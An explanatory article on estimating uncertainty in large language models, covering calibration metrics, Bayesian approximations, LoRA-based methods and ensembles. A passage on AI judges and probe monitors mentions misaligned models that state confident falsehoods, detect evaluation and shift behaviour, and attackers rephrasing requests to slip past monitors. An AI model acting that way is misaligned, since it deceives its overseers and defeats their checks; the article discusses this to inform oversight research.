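# Uncertainty estimation for large foundation models: why Bayesian and ensemble methods struggle at scale and under misaligned goals

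## What does it mean for a large AI model to be uncertain, and who needs to know?

Uncertainty estimation is the study of how far to trust a particular output of a model. A language model can answer questions about a famous capital and a forgotten treaty in the same assured tone, though it is much more likely to be wrong about the treaty. An uncertainty estimate is a number or phrase that distinguishes the two cases before anyone checks the answers. Researchers developed the classical methods on small neural networks. Bayesian methods replace a network's single set of weights with a probability distribution over possible weights, while ensemble methods train several networks separately and compare their predictions. Both have problems on the models that companies now deploy, partly because of how developers build those models.

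### Pretraining, post-training and adapters

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer pretrains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Most of those discussed here are language models. In pretraining, the network processes a very large body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the network's behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting base model continues text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by tuning it on example answers, on human preferences between answers, or by reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely.

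People rarely retrain all of the finished model to specialise it. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 adapter adds the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix. These two smaller matrices contain 65,536 numbers in total, 1/256 as many as the original. Training several adapters for one model therefore takes far less compute than pretraining several models independently.

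### Coins and dates

A model asked whether the next toss of a fair coin will land heads should give a probability of one half. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that no further training can reduce it, because the input does not determine the outcome. The model may also give one half when asked whether an obscure seventeenth-century treaty carries an odd or an even date, if its training data never mentioned the treaty. Here the date is fixed and could be found in an archive. The uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from the model's own lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data or a better model. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) draws the same contrast between a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail.

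The difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty hardly matters if the model has to bet at once, because a probability of one half supports the same bet either way. It starts to matter when the model can do something else. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) recommend asking a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and looking up the answer or handing the case to someone else when a fact is missing. A single probability cannot distinguish these two situations. They also point out that a deployed language model is one fixed set of weights, and that a calculation that treats those weights as certain will count all of the model's uncertainty as aleatoric, even the part that comes from ignorance. Separating out the epistemic part requires a range of plausible models, such as a posterior (the distribution over weights given the data)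 or an ensemble whose members may disagree.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty also shifts with the information available. Filming the toss with a fast enough camera would make some of the coin's uncertainty reducible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a similar example for a classifier, in which two groups of data points overlap on one feature but separate cleanly once a second is measured. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) therefore call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall on either side depending on the features and the class of models. The convention is still useful if whoever uses it says what information counts as obtainable.

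*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a separate distinction between confidence and uncertainty. Confidence is the estimated probability that one specific answer is correct, while uncertainty, in the paper's narrower sense, is the spread of the model's probability over all possible answers. Suppose a model gives 40% to the year 1648. The other 60% might all be on one other year, or it might be split across sixty years at 1% each. Confidence in 1648 is 0.4 in both cases, but the entropy, the usual measure of spread, is about 1 bit in the first case and 4.5 bits in the second. Confidence helps in deciding whether to accept an answer, and spread helps in deciding whether to rely on the model for the question at all. Because spread is not a probability, it can be judged only by how well it ranks questions from safe to risky.

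### Marking ten answers

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, meaning that a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a program that reads retinal scans. If it is calibrated, eight in ten of the eyes it rates at an 80% chance of disease should be diseased. They add that a doctor would treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease quite differently from one with a 30% chance, though the program would label neither scan as diseased.

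Suppose a language model answers ten questions. It attaches confidence 0.9 to six answers, of which five are right, and 0.4 to the other four, of which one is right. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Accuracy is 0.83 in the first group, a gap of 0.07, and 0.25 in the second, a gap of 0.15. Weighting these gaps by 6/10 and 4/10 gives an ECE of 0.10.

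The Brier score is the average of (c − y)² over all answers, where c is the model's confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model gives six answers at 0.9 confidence, five of them right, and four at 0.4, one of them right. At 0.9, each right answer adds 0.01 to the total and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.4, the right answer adds 0.36 and each wrong one adds 0.16. The total is 1.70, so the score is 0.17. The log score is the average of −ln c for right answers and −ln(1 − c) for wrong ones. For the same ten answers it is 0.53, with the wrong answer at 0.9 adding 2.30 to the total and each right answer at 0.9 adding 0.11. Under the log score, the penalty for a wrong answer given with total certainty is infinite.

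Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a reporter minimizes its expected penalty by stating its true probability. (With the sign reversed, the honest report maximizes the expected score.) For the Brier score, if the true probability is p and the report is c, the expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c². This equals (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest at c = p. Some plausible alternatives are not proper. If the penalty is the absolute difference between c and y, a reporter whose true probability is 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1.

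A second model gives the same ten answers but attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every one. Six of the ten are right, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Lin and colleagues observe that this is true of any predictor that always reports the base rate, the overall share of correct answers. The model lacks discrimination, which is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The ten answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In the first model, the right answer has the higher confidence in 15 pairs, the lower in one, and the same in eight, so the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79.

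| Measure | Confidence of 0.9 or 0.4 | Always 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Calibration error alone ranks the useless model above the first one. AUROC ignores calibration, so halving every confidence does not change it. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well a model separates answers that are likely to be correct from those that are not. For the first model, the base rate alone gives 0.24, miscalibration adds 0.012, and separating likely from unlikely answers subtracts 0.082, for a score of 0.17.

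Ten answers are far too few for a real evaluation. Lin and colleagues warn that even with thousands, the calibration error depends on how the evaluator groups the answers, and a different grouping can change which method scores best. Good calibration also may not carry over to new conditions. Rudner and Toner imagine a self-driving car trained on San Francisco's roads and then sent to Boston in winter. Even if the car's confidence was well calibrated on dry streets, it may not be in snow.

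Users of commercial models seldom get even a laboratory measurement of calibration. GPT-4's release report included calibration curves, but Hu and colleagues found no calibration metrics in the reports they reviewed for later major models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6.

### Abstaining, asking and escalating

The simplest use of a confidence estimate is to withhold doubtful answers. If the first model in the example answers only when its confidence is 0.9, it answers six questions instead of ten, and its error rate falls from 40% to 17%. A threshold can't lower the error rate of the model that always reports 0.6, because it keeps either all of that model's answers or none.

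In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training AI agents with a reward model, a network that learns from human feedback to score an agent's behaviour. They wanted the reward model to express uncertainty so that, during training, its estimates could help identify where human feedback would be most informative, a technique called active learning. Later, the agent could defer to a human or act cautiously when uncertainty was high, for instance on an input unlike anything in the training data. The researchers judged that deep learning at the time could not yet estimate uncertainty well enough to handle such inputs reliably, even though deferring matters most there.

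By 2025, the one that needed advice was often another AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to oversee very capable systems. An AI judge checks the main system's output, and because it has to do so at scale, it will often be cheaper to run and weaker than the system it checks. This can work if the judge passes the cases it cannot handle to a stronger model or a more thorough procedure. Shah, Irpan and colleagues therefore want the judge's uncertainty calibrated against the most reliable oversight available, so that when the judge is 80% confident in a verdict, the best available check agrees with it 80% of the time.

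One view is that a model becomes calibrated without extra work when developers train it on the target distribution with a proper scoring rule such as cross-entropy, also called the log score. Rudner and Toner say more cautiously that such training discourages confident errors to some extent but doesn't necessarily produce calibrated probabilities. Neither view gives reason to assume that a judge adapted from a general-purpose language model is calibrated, since nobody trained it on the verdicts it now has to give.

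There is some evidence that escalating uncertain cases to a stronger model improves accuracy. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) paired a small reward model, which picks the better of two responses, with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it decides. On RewardBench, a test of such choices, the small model alone was right 87.3% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 alone 92.3%. Sending the 24.1% most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 90.6%, while sending the same number at random gave 88.2%. DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs, so it is fairer to compare the two methods at equal running time. In the time it needed for those pairs, DeepSeek-R1 could judge 42.5% of all pairs if they were chosen at random, but this raised accuracy to only 89.1%.

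Xu and colleagues sent pairs with high epistemic uncertainty to a stronger judge. They estimated this uncertainty from how far a pair lay from the reward model's training data. They reasoned that a stronger judge cannot help much when people's preferences are divided. This is sensible, but a comparison with random routing shows only that their estimate is informative, not that separating epistemic uncertainty from divided preferences produced the gain.

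*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tests a similar approach on requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe, which is a small classifier, first scores each request by reading activations (internal signals) that the monitored model already computes, so it needs little extra computation. Requests with low scores were let through, those with high scores were flagged, and the rest went to a full language model. With about 8% of cases going to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the error bars are wide. Google has deployed probes informed by this work, but the results for the combined system come from testing.

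In this arrangement, the stronger model receives only requests with scores in the middle band, so a harmful request confidently scored as innocent never reaches it. Some harmful requests will occasionally get such a score by accident, but someone who can try many phrasings has reason to seek one deliberately. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

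Shah and colleagues point out that a misaligned model may itself be the adversary its overseers face. They write that Bayesian methods and ensembles are often difficult to scale to large language models. Researchers have turned to substitutes that use the model's own command of language: asking it to state its confidence, measuring whether its answers keep the same meaning under small changes, or probing its activations. Shah and colleagues call the results promising but say many challenges remain. Some arise only with misaligned systems, by which they mean systems that knowingly cause harm against the developer's intent. For example, such a system may give confident answers that it knows are false but that human reviewers fail to catch. It may also recognise that a judge is evaluating it and change its behaviour accordingly, in which case its stated confidence depends on its goals as well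 as its knowledge.

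## Why can Bayes' rule not simply be applied to a large model's weights?

The usual explanation is that large models have too many parameters. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason Bayesian and ensemble methods do not transfer easily to language models. The number of parameters explains why nobody has an exact posterior over a large language model's weights, but it is also doubtful how useful one would be. In 2021, researchers came close to the exact calculation on a small image classifier. The Bayesian average predicted better than an ordinary trained network on clean images, but much worse on some damaged ones.

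### The posterior and the averaged prediction

Write w for all of a network's weights together and D for its training data. The calculation starts from a prior, p(w), which assigns a plausibility to every setting of the weights before training. Most researchers use a bell curve centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training data. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one:

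p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

To predict an output y for a new input x, the Bayesian method averages the predictions of all possible networks, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Ordinary training searches for a single setting of the weights w at which p(D | w) p(w) is high, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, and does not account for other settings.

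Suppose three settings of the weights fit the training text equally well, but give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the obscure treaty has an odd date. The average is 0.5, and the wide spread shows that the training text does not settle the answer. For the fair coin, all three settings give 0.5, so the average is the same but there is no spread.

Neither integral has a formula when the likelihood comes from a neural network, and trying every combination of weights is infeasible even for a tiny network. Two possible values for each of 300 weights would give about 2 × 10^90 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Drawing weights at random from the prior also fails, because practically none of the draws would fit the data. One alternative is to draw samples from the posterior itself and average their predictions. The other is to replace the posterior with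 a simpler distribution that is easy to sample. Both avoid computing p(D), because they depend only on how much more plausible one setting of the weights is than another.

### Five ways to approximate it

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the method most faithful to the true posterior, but it also requires the most computation. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape that is lowest where the posterior is highest. In each round, the algorithm gives the particle a random push and follows its motion in many small steps, computing the gradient of the loss over the entire training set at every step. It then accepts or rejects the end point using a rule that corrects for the error these steps introduce. If the algorithm runs for long enough, the particle's positions after each round are samples from the true posterior.

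In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Their main test used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, and 40,960 small images from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset. Each round took 70,248 steps, and each step needed a full pass over the images. Three runs of 290 rounds each required about 61 million passes, compared with a few hundred for ordinary training. The team did not propose HMC as a practical method. Developers typically train a large language model on roughly one pass through its data, so at the same number of passes per sample, a single sample would take as much compute as tens of thousands of pretraining runs. Samplers such as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics need less compute because they estimate each gradient from a small batch of data and skip the accept-or-reject step,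 but these shortcuts introduce some bias.

Variational inference turns the integral into an optimisation problem. The researcher picks a simple family of distributions, usually a Gaussian q(w) with its own mean m and standard deviation σ for each weight, and training minimises

λ × (average loss of weights drawn from q) + KL(q ‖ p)

Here λ is usually the number of training examples, and the KL divergence measures how far q has moved from the prior. At each step the algorithm draws weights from q, computes the gradient at those weights, and adjusts both m and σ. The loss term narrows q around weights that fit well, while the KL term keeps q close to the broad prior. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that learning both m and σ doubles the number of learnable parameters.

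Even so, one σ per weight does not record how the weights depend on each other. Suppose the data determine that two weights add up to 1 but do not constrain either one alone. In the posterior, one weight is high whenever the other is low. A Gaussian with separate standard deviations cannot represent this, so it understates the uncertainty in each weight or overstates the uncertainty in their sum. Recording every such relation requires a full covariance matrix, which has an entry for every pair of weights. For 7 billion weights, that is (7 × 10^9)², or 4.9 × 10^19 entries. At two bytes each, they would fill about 100 exabytes, while the weights themselves take 14 gigabytes. Because the matrix is symmetric, only half of it needs to be stored, but that still takes 49 exabytes.

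The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network, measures how sharply the log posterior curves around the MAP solution, and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature. With one weight and a curvature of 100, the variance would be 1/100 and the standard deviation 0.1. With many weights, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, and its inverse is the covariance, which is again too large to store. A common remedy, Kronecker factoring (KFAC), approximates each layer's curvature with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, this replaces 2.8 × 10^14 entries with about 34 million. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), who argue for Bayesian deep learning in *Position*, note that the method adds no computation to training. The curvature calculation afterwards takes about as much computation as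 a few more passes through the data.

Monte Carlo dropout builds on dropout, a common training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step to discourage the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off when training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network perhaps ten times, and treats the ten predictions as if they came from ten posterior samples. The network must have been trained with dropout on, so *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists Monte Carlo dropout among the methods that require full training. The developer also sets the dropout rate by hand. If the rate is fixed, the random switching stays just as strong however much data arrives, whereas a posterior would narrow.

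SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) continues training with a modified learning rate after the network has found a good solution. The weights move around that solution, and SWAG fits a Gaussian to the values they take. This takes little more compute than ordinary training.

| Method | Extra training cost | What it stores | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Tens of thousands of passes over the data per sample | A full copy of the weights per sample | Nothing, given unlimited time |
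| Variational inference, one σ per weight | From almost none to about double | Two numbers per weight | Relations between weights, and distant solutions |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None, if the network trained with dropout | The ordinary weights | Any narrowing as data accumulate |
| Laplace approximation | A few passes after training | The weights and a compressed curvature matrix | Distant solutions |
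| SWAG | Slight | Average weights and a summary of their movement | Distant solutions |

Papamarkou and colleagues consider the Gaussian methods fundamentally local, because each describes the posterior around one solution, and a neural network's posterior has many. The members of a deep ensemble start from different random weights, so together they reach more of these solutions and can serve as a rough approximation of the posterior. Papamarkou and colleagues see a deeper flaw in Gaussian approximations, which is that they depend on how the network is parametrised. Two parametrisations that describe exactly the same functions can give different uncertainty estimates.

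All five methods also require extra computation at prediction time, because each sampled set of weights generally needs its own run through the network. With ten samples, a language model would need about ten times the computation for each answer.

Izmailov and colleagues compared some of these shortcuts with HMC, which gave them something close to the true posterior. HMC classified 89.6% of clean test images correctly, compared with 83.4% for an ordinary network and 88.5% for a deep ensemble of 50 networks. The ensemble's top choice matched HMC's on 91.5% of images, compared with 88.8% for standard variational inference and 94% between separate HMC runs. The ensemble therefore came closer to the Bayesian answer than variational inference did, even though it was not derived from Bayes' rule and variational inference was designed to approximate the posterior. Even HMC may not have found the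 whole posterior. Separate runs mostly agreed in their predictions, but some individual weights settled in different regions, and no test can rule out a large region that none of the runs visited.

### Language models and their adapters

*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) set out to show that variational training can work on large networks, which researchers had doubted for years. It uses an optimiser called IVON (improved variational online Newton). Adam, the standard optimiser, sets its step sizes using a running average of each weight's squared gradients. IVON instead keeps a running estimate of the loss's curvature, which it uses to set both the step sizes and σ. At each step it draws a weight θ from q, computes the gradient g at that point, and takes g(θ − m)/σ² as a noisy estimate of the curvature. If the gradient consistently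 pulls the weight back towards its mean, the loss is sharply curved there, the data determine the weight closely, and σ shrinks. An earlier version needed the squared gradient of every training example separately, which doubled the computation. IVON needs only one extra multiplication per weight and runs about as fast as Adam.

Shen and colleagues used IVON to train a 773-million-weight version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from scratch on about 50 billion tokens. This model is about a ninth the size of the 7-billion-weight model in the storage example. Its perplexity on unseen text was 12.6, compared with 13.0 when trained with a variant of Adam. Perplexity is the exponential of the log score per token, so the log score improved from 2.56 to 2.53. The main doubt about variational training at this scale was that it would reduce accuracy, and here it did not. Perplexity is a weaker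 measure of whether the model is less confident when it is wrong.

IVON's calibration figures come from image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, averaging predictions over 64 draws from IVON's posterior gave an expected calibration error of 0.022. The error was 0.066 with the Adam variant, a weak baseline for this task, and 0.038 with plain stochastic gradient descent. Using only IVON's mean weights gave 0.035, so most of IVON's advantage over plain gradient descent came from the averaging, which takes 64 runs of the network per image.

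A Bayesian treatment may also be unnecessary during pretraining. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* that its benefits there are unclear, because the datasets are huge and large pretrained models are already reasonably well calibrated. Fine-tuned models tend to be overconfident, particularly after training on a small dataset, and fine-tuning uses little enough compute to leave room for the extra computation a Bayesian method needs.

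Their method, Laplace-LoRA, applies the Laplace approximation to a LoRA adapter. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the adapter in the usual way.
2. Estimate the curvature F of the loss around the resulting adapter weights, using Kronecker factors.
3. Combine it with a Gaussian prior of variance 1/λ to get the covariance Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.
4. For a new question, approximate the network by a straight-line function of the adapter weights. Uncertainty about the weights then becomes a Gaussian over the scores that the network gives to each possible answer.
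5. Draw sets of scores from that Gaussian, convert each set into probabilities, and average them.

Yang and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, to which the adapter added about 6 million. A full covariance matrix would be too big even for the adapter alone, with 3.6 × 10^13 entries taking up 72 terabytes. Kronecker factoring would not shrink it enough, because one of the two factors for each adapter matrix is as large as the weight matrix that LoRA was meant to avoid training. They therefore compress that factor further. They report considerably better calibration on six sets of common-sense questions, and on questions from outside the fine-tuning data. All the questions were multiple choice or true/false, so the model's answer was a single token and averaging probabilities was straightforward. In a long free-form answer, each sampled adapter might produce different text.

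Later methods mostly change when uncertainty is introduced. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two of them. BLoB (Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation) learns a mean and a variance for one of the adapter's two matrices during fine-tuning. Training-Free Bayesianization adds Gaussian noise to a finished adapter's weights and searches for an acceptable noise level without further training. Ou and colleagues rate its computational demands as medium and those of BLoB and Laplace-LoRA as high.

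*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking results, on the largest models. It treats the adapter as probabilistic, with ordinary LoRA as the special case of zero uncertainty. The method adds about 420,000 parameters and takes about 1.2 times as long to train as LoRA. On models with 7 to 30 billion weights, it cut the expected calibration error by up to 84%, with competitive accuracy. That would reduce an error of 0.25 to 0.04, but 84% is the best case, and an overconfident adapter trained on little data has plenty of room for improvement.

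*BaLoRA* (2026) makes the amount of noise in the adapter depend on the input. The average of its noisy outputs is the same as an ordinary adapter's output, so developers can merge the adapter into the main weights and run the model without extra computation. But the merged model gives only a single prediction, so developers who want the spread of the noisy outputs still have to compute it.

What every one of these adapter methods computes is

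p(y | x, D) ≈ ∫ p(y | x, W₀, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

where θ stands for the adapter's weights, D is now only the fine-tuning data, and W₀ is the pretrained model, which never varies. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for such methods on models that process images as well as text, likewise places the prior for Laplace-LoRA on the adapter alone. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, more than 99.9% of the weights were outside the calculation. Suppose the pretrained model absorbed a wrong date for the treaty, and a developer then fine-tunes it on medical questions. The posterior over the adapter covers the different ways in which those medical questions might have changed the model. It does not cover the other dates the model might have learned from a different collection of text. Good calibration on the medical questions is useful to the developer, but it is no evidence that the model's uncertainty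 about the treaty has improved.

### Would an exact posterior be enough?

Even if a developer had enough compute to average over the exact posterior of a full language model, the result would still depend on the prior, and nobody knows what a good prior over weights looks like. The effect of an individual weight is uninterpretable, so, as *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) observes, researchers cannot design a prior that expresses real knowledge. They use a bell curve centered on zero because it is convenient.

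A harmless-looking prior over weights can imply a strange belief about what the network does. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew weights for ResNet-20 from a standard normal prior, and a typical resulting classifier put nearly every image into the same few classes. But Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of prior made little difference on film reviews, where accuracy ranged from 86.3% to 86.9% across three families of prior and a wide range of variances worked well. They concluded that the network's architecture matters more than the prior over its weights. Adapters make choosing a prior somewhat easier, because an adapter with weights of zero leaves the pretrained model unchanged. A prior centred on zero therefore expresses a belief that someone might hold, that fine-tuning should not change the model much.

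#### Cold posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues also reported that the posterior itself predicted poorly. They raised it to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature. T = 1 gives the posterior that Bayes' rule prescribes, and T = 0.1 gives the one that would result if every training example appeared ten times and the prior were sharpened to match. A sound posterior should not need this adjustment, because it already weights the evidence correctly. Yet on both CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews, predictions were best at temperatures well below 1, and at T = 1 they were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. The team found no sign that inaccurate sampling was to blame. Changing the variance of the prior did not remove the effect either, and in a further test it grew stronger as networks became deeper or wider. They also noted that, as of early 2020, no company had publicly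 announced using a Bayesian neural network in production.

Izmailov and colleagues disputed this a year later. Using the same kinds of network, they got better results with HMC at T = 1 than with ordinary training or deep ensembles. They traced the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation, which adds flipped and shifted copies of each picture to the training set. The copies carry some extra information, but less than new pictures would, so it is unclear how many examples the likelihood should count. Lowering the temperature may partly make up for a miscount. This convincingly explains the picture results, but it cannot explain the results on film reviews, where Wenzel and colleagues used no augmentation and still found that colder was better, while Izmailov and colleagues found T = 1 best.

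It is still unclear how much each example should count when training a language model. Shen and colleagues set IVON's λ to the number of training examples, as Bayes' rule requires, except when fine-tuning on small datasets. But successive sentences of a document are hardly independent evidence, and web text contains many near-copies, so the right count for pretraining data isn't obvious.

#### Damaged pictures

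Izmailov and colleagues' most unexpected result was that HMC did no better than a single ordinary network on damaged pictures. Across 16 kinds of damage at varying strengths, HMC's accuracy fell to 70.9%, compared with 71.0% for the single network, 77.0% for the deep ensemble and 75.4% for standard variational inference. A follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), describes an extreme case in which the Bayesian average classified 44% of heavily pixelated pictures correctly and the ordinary network 69%, although the Bayesian average had been ahead by more than five points on clean pictures.

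They explain the failure with images of handwritten digits, whose corners are always black. A corner pixel has the value zero, so the weight attached to it is multiplied by zero in every training example. The weight therefore has no effect on the likelihood, and its posterior is the same as its prior. If noise brightens that pixel in a test image, each sampled network multiplies the new value by a random weight drawn from the prior and passes the result to the next layer. Ordinary training avoids this problem because its penalty on large weights pushes the unused weight to zero, so the network ignores the corner. The same problem arises with any fixed linear relation between inputs in the training data, such as two pixels that always have equal values, so it extends well beyond black corners.

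This helps reconcile the findings on priors. Almost any reasonable prior will do on inputs like the training data, because the data overwhelm it. The choice matters more on unfamiliar inputs, where the prior determines much of the prediction and where people most want an uncertainty estimate.

A defender of Bayesian methods could argue that random answers on strange inputs honestly express uncertainty, as long as their average is unsure, and there is some evidence for this. When Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used confidence to separate familiar pictures from two unfamiliar sets, HMC had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.88, slightly better than a deep ensemble's 0.85 on both. However, methods built for the task reached up to 0.99 on one of the sets. On the damaged pictures, HMC was also the worst of the methods they tested by log-likelihood, which rewards well-placed doubt.

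Laplace-LoRA behaves differently on unfamiliar inputs. Its mean scores are always those of the ordinary fine-tuned model, so random weights cannot shift them. In directions of the adapter's weights that the fine-tuning data did not constrain, the curvature F is zero and the variance is 1/λ, the same as the prior's. The predicted uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends heavily on λ, which Yang and colleagues choose by how well it accounts for training data that contain no such inputs.

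As a remedy, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues also propose a prior that keeps weights small along directions where the training data never vary. It makes Bayesian networks more robust to many kinds of damage to the inputs. A researcher has to look at the training inputs before choosing this prior.

#### A fair coin and two wrong theories

Bayes' rule can only distribute belief among the hypotheses it starts with. Take a fair coin and a model that allows just two possibilities, a heads rate of 0.3 or one of 0.65, which it considers equally likely. After 200 flips with 100 heads, the evidence favours 0.65 by a factor of

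(0.65 × 0.35)^100 / (0.3 × 0.7)^100 = (0.2275 / 0.21)^100 ≈ 3,000

After 400 flips, half of them heads, the odds are about 9 million to 1 in favor of the hypothesis that the probability of heads is 0.65. Its posterior probability is above 99.9%, and the model predicts heads on the next flip with a probability of 0.65. Both hypotheses are false, but this one is slightly less wrong, and each pair of one head and one tail multiplies its advantage. An observer who measured epistemic uncertainty by the spread of the posterior would conclude that almost nothing was left to learn.

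A small change in the data would also reverse the conclusion. If the coin had come up heads 90 times instead of 100, the same calculation would have favoured 0.3 by about 780 to 1. A fair coin gives 90 heads or fewer about one time in eleven, so two careful observers could each become nearly certain of a different wrong value.

Statisticians call this misspecification. With the coin, the posterior becomes too narrow around a bad answer. The damaged pictures posed a different problem, because a good network was available, as the ordinary one showed, but the posterior stayed too wide in directions the data did not cover. A neural network with billions of weights can represent far more than two hypotheses, but even these may not include a good enough one. *Soft Specialists* (Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan, 2026) argues that post-training data often contain conflicting demands, such as being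 helpful and refusing dangerous requests, that no single set of weights can fully satisfy. Bayes' rule scores each set of weights on all of the data, so with enough data it settles on the best compromise.

A possible solution is to judge hypotheses by how well they predict together. In the coin example, a mixture that gives 0.3 a weight of 3/7 and 0.65 a weight of 4/7 predicts heads with a probability of exactly 0.5. Bayes' rule will not settle on this mixture, because it scores each hypothesis on its own predictions. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues train a group of LoRA adapters with an adjustable objective. At one end of its range, the objective matches ordinary variational inference. At the other, it scores only the joint prediction, so adapters can specialise in different parts of the data. The resulting disagreement differs somewhat in meaning from a posterior's spread, because it comes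 from the lack of a hypothesis that fits, and more coin flips would never reduce it.

#### The case for persisting

Papamarkou and 24 colleagues accept many of these difficulties but think the work should continue. They think it is needed more now because people use models on problems unlike their training data and act on the answers. They expect the greatest benefit where data are scarce, as in fine-tuning, personalisation and scientific experiments, and where a system can hand over to a human when it is unsure. The adapter results since then support their expectation about fine-tuning.

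They also think critics exaggerate the computing resources that Bayesian methods need. SWAG and the Laplace approximation add little to training, and in one study they cite, Bayesian networks had up to four times fewer parameters than ordinary ones. For large models they favour hybrids that represent uncertainty in a small part of the network, such as its last layer, and use single values for the rest. This makes the calculation feasible but, like the adapter methods, ignores uncertainty outside the chosen part.

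Their opening example is less persuasive. In January 2024 they gave two chat assistants the chemical formula of sulphuric acid in a text notation and asked whether its name was osmium tetroxide. Both said yes, and in their answers one wrote that it was 100% confident and the other 90%. A posterior over weights changes the probabilities that a model computes for each token, but this would not necessarily make the percentages it writes more accurate.

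Papamarkou and colleagues, who work in this field, write that if estimating uncertainty costs much more than making a single prediction, a developer might do better to spend the money on a more accurate model. They also list as an open question whether any scalable Bayesian method can outperform a deep ensemble.

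## How much of what large models do not know shows up as disagreement between them?

A deep ensemble needs no prior and no posterior, only repeated training. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed it as a simpler alternative to Bayesian networks. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a proper scoring rule, such as the log score, as the training loss.
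2. Start M copies of the network from different random weights. The recommended default is five.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole dataset, shuffled in its own order.
4. For a new input, run all M networks and average their probabilities with equal weights.

Bagging, the older practice of training each ensemble member on its own random resample of the data, made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each network learns from less. Random starting weights and data shuffling already gave the networks enough variety.

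An ensemble gives its members equal weight no matter how much data arrives, whereas the posterior in the coin example concentrated on one false theory. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore expected ensembles to do better when the network cannot represent the true model.

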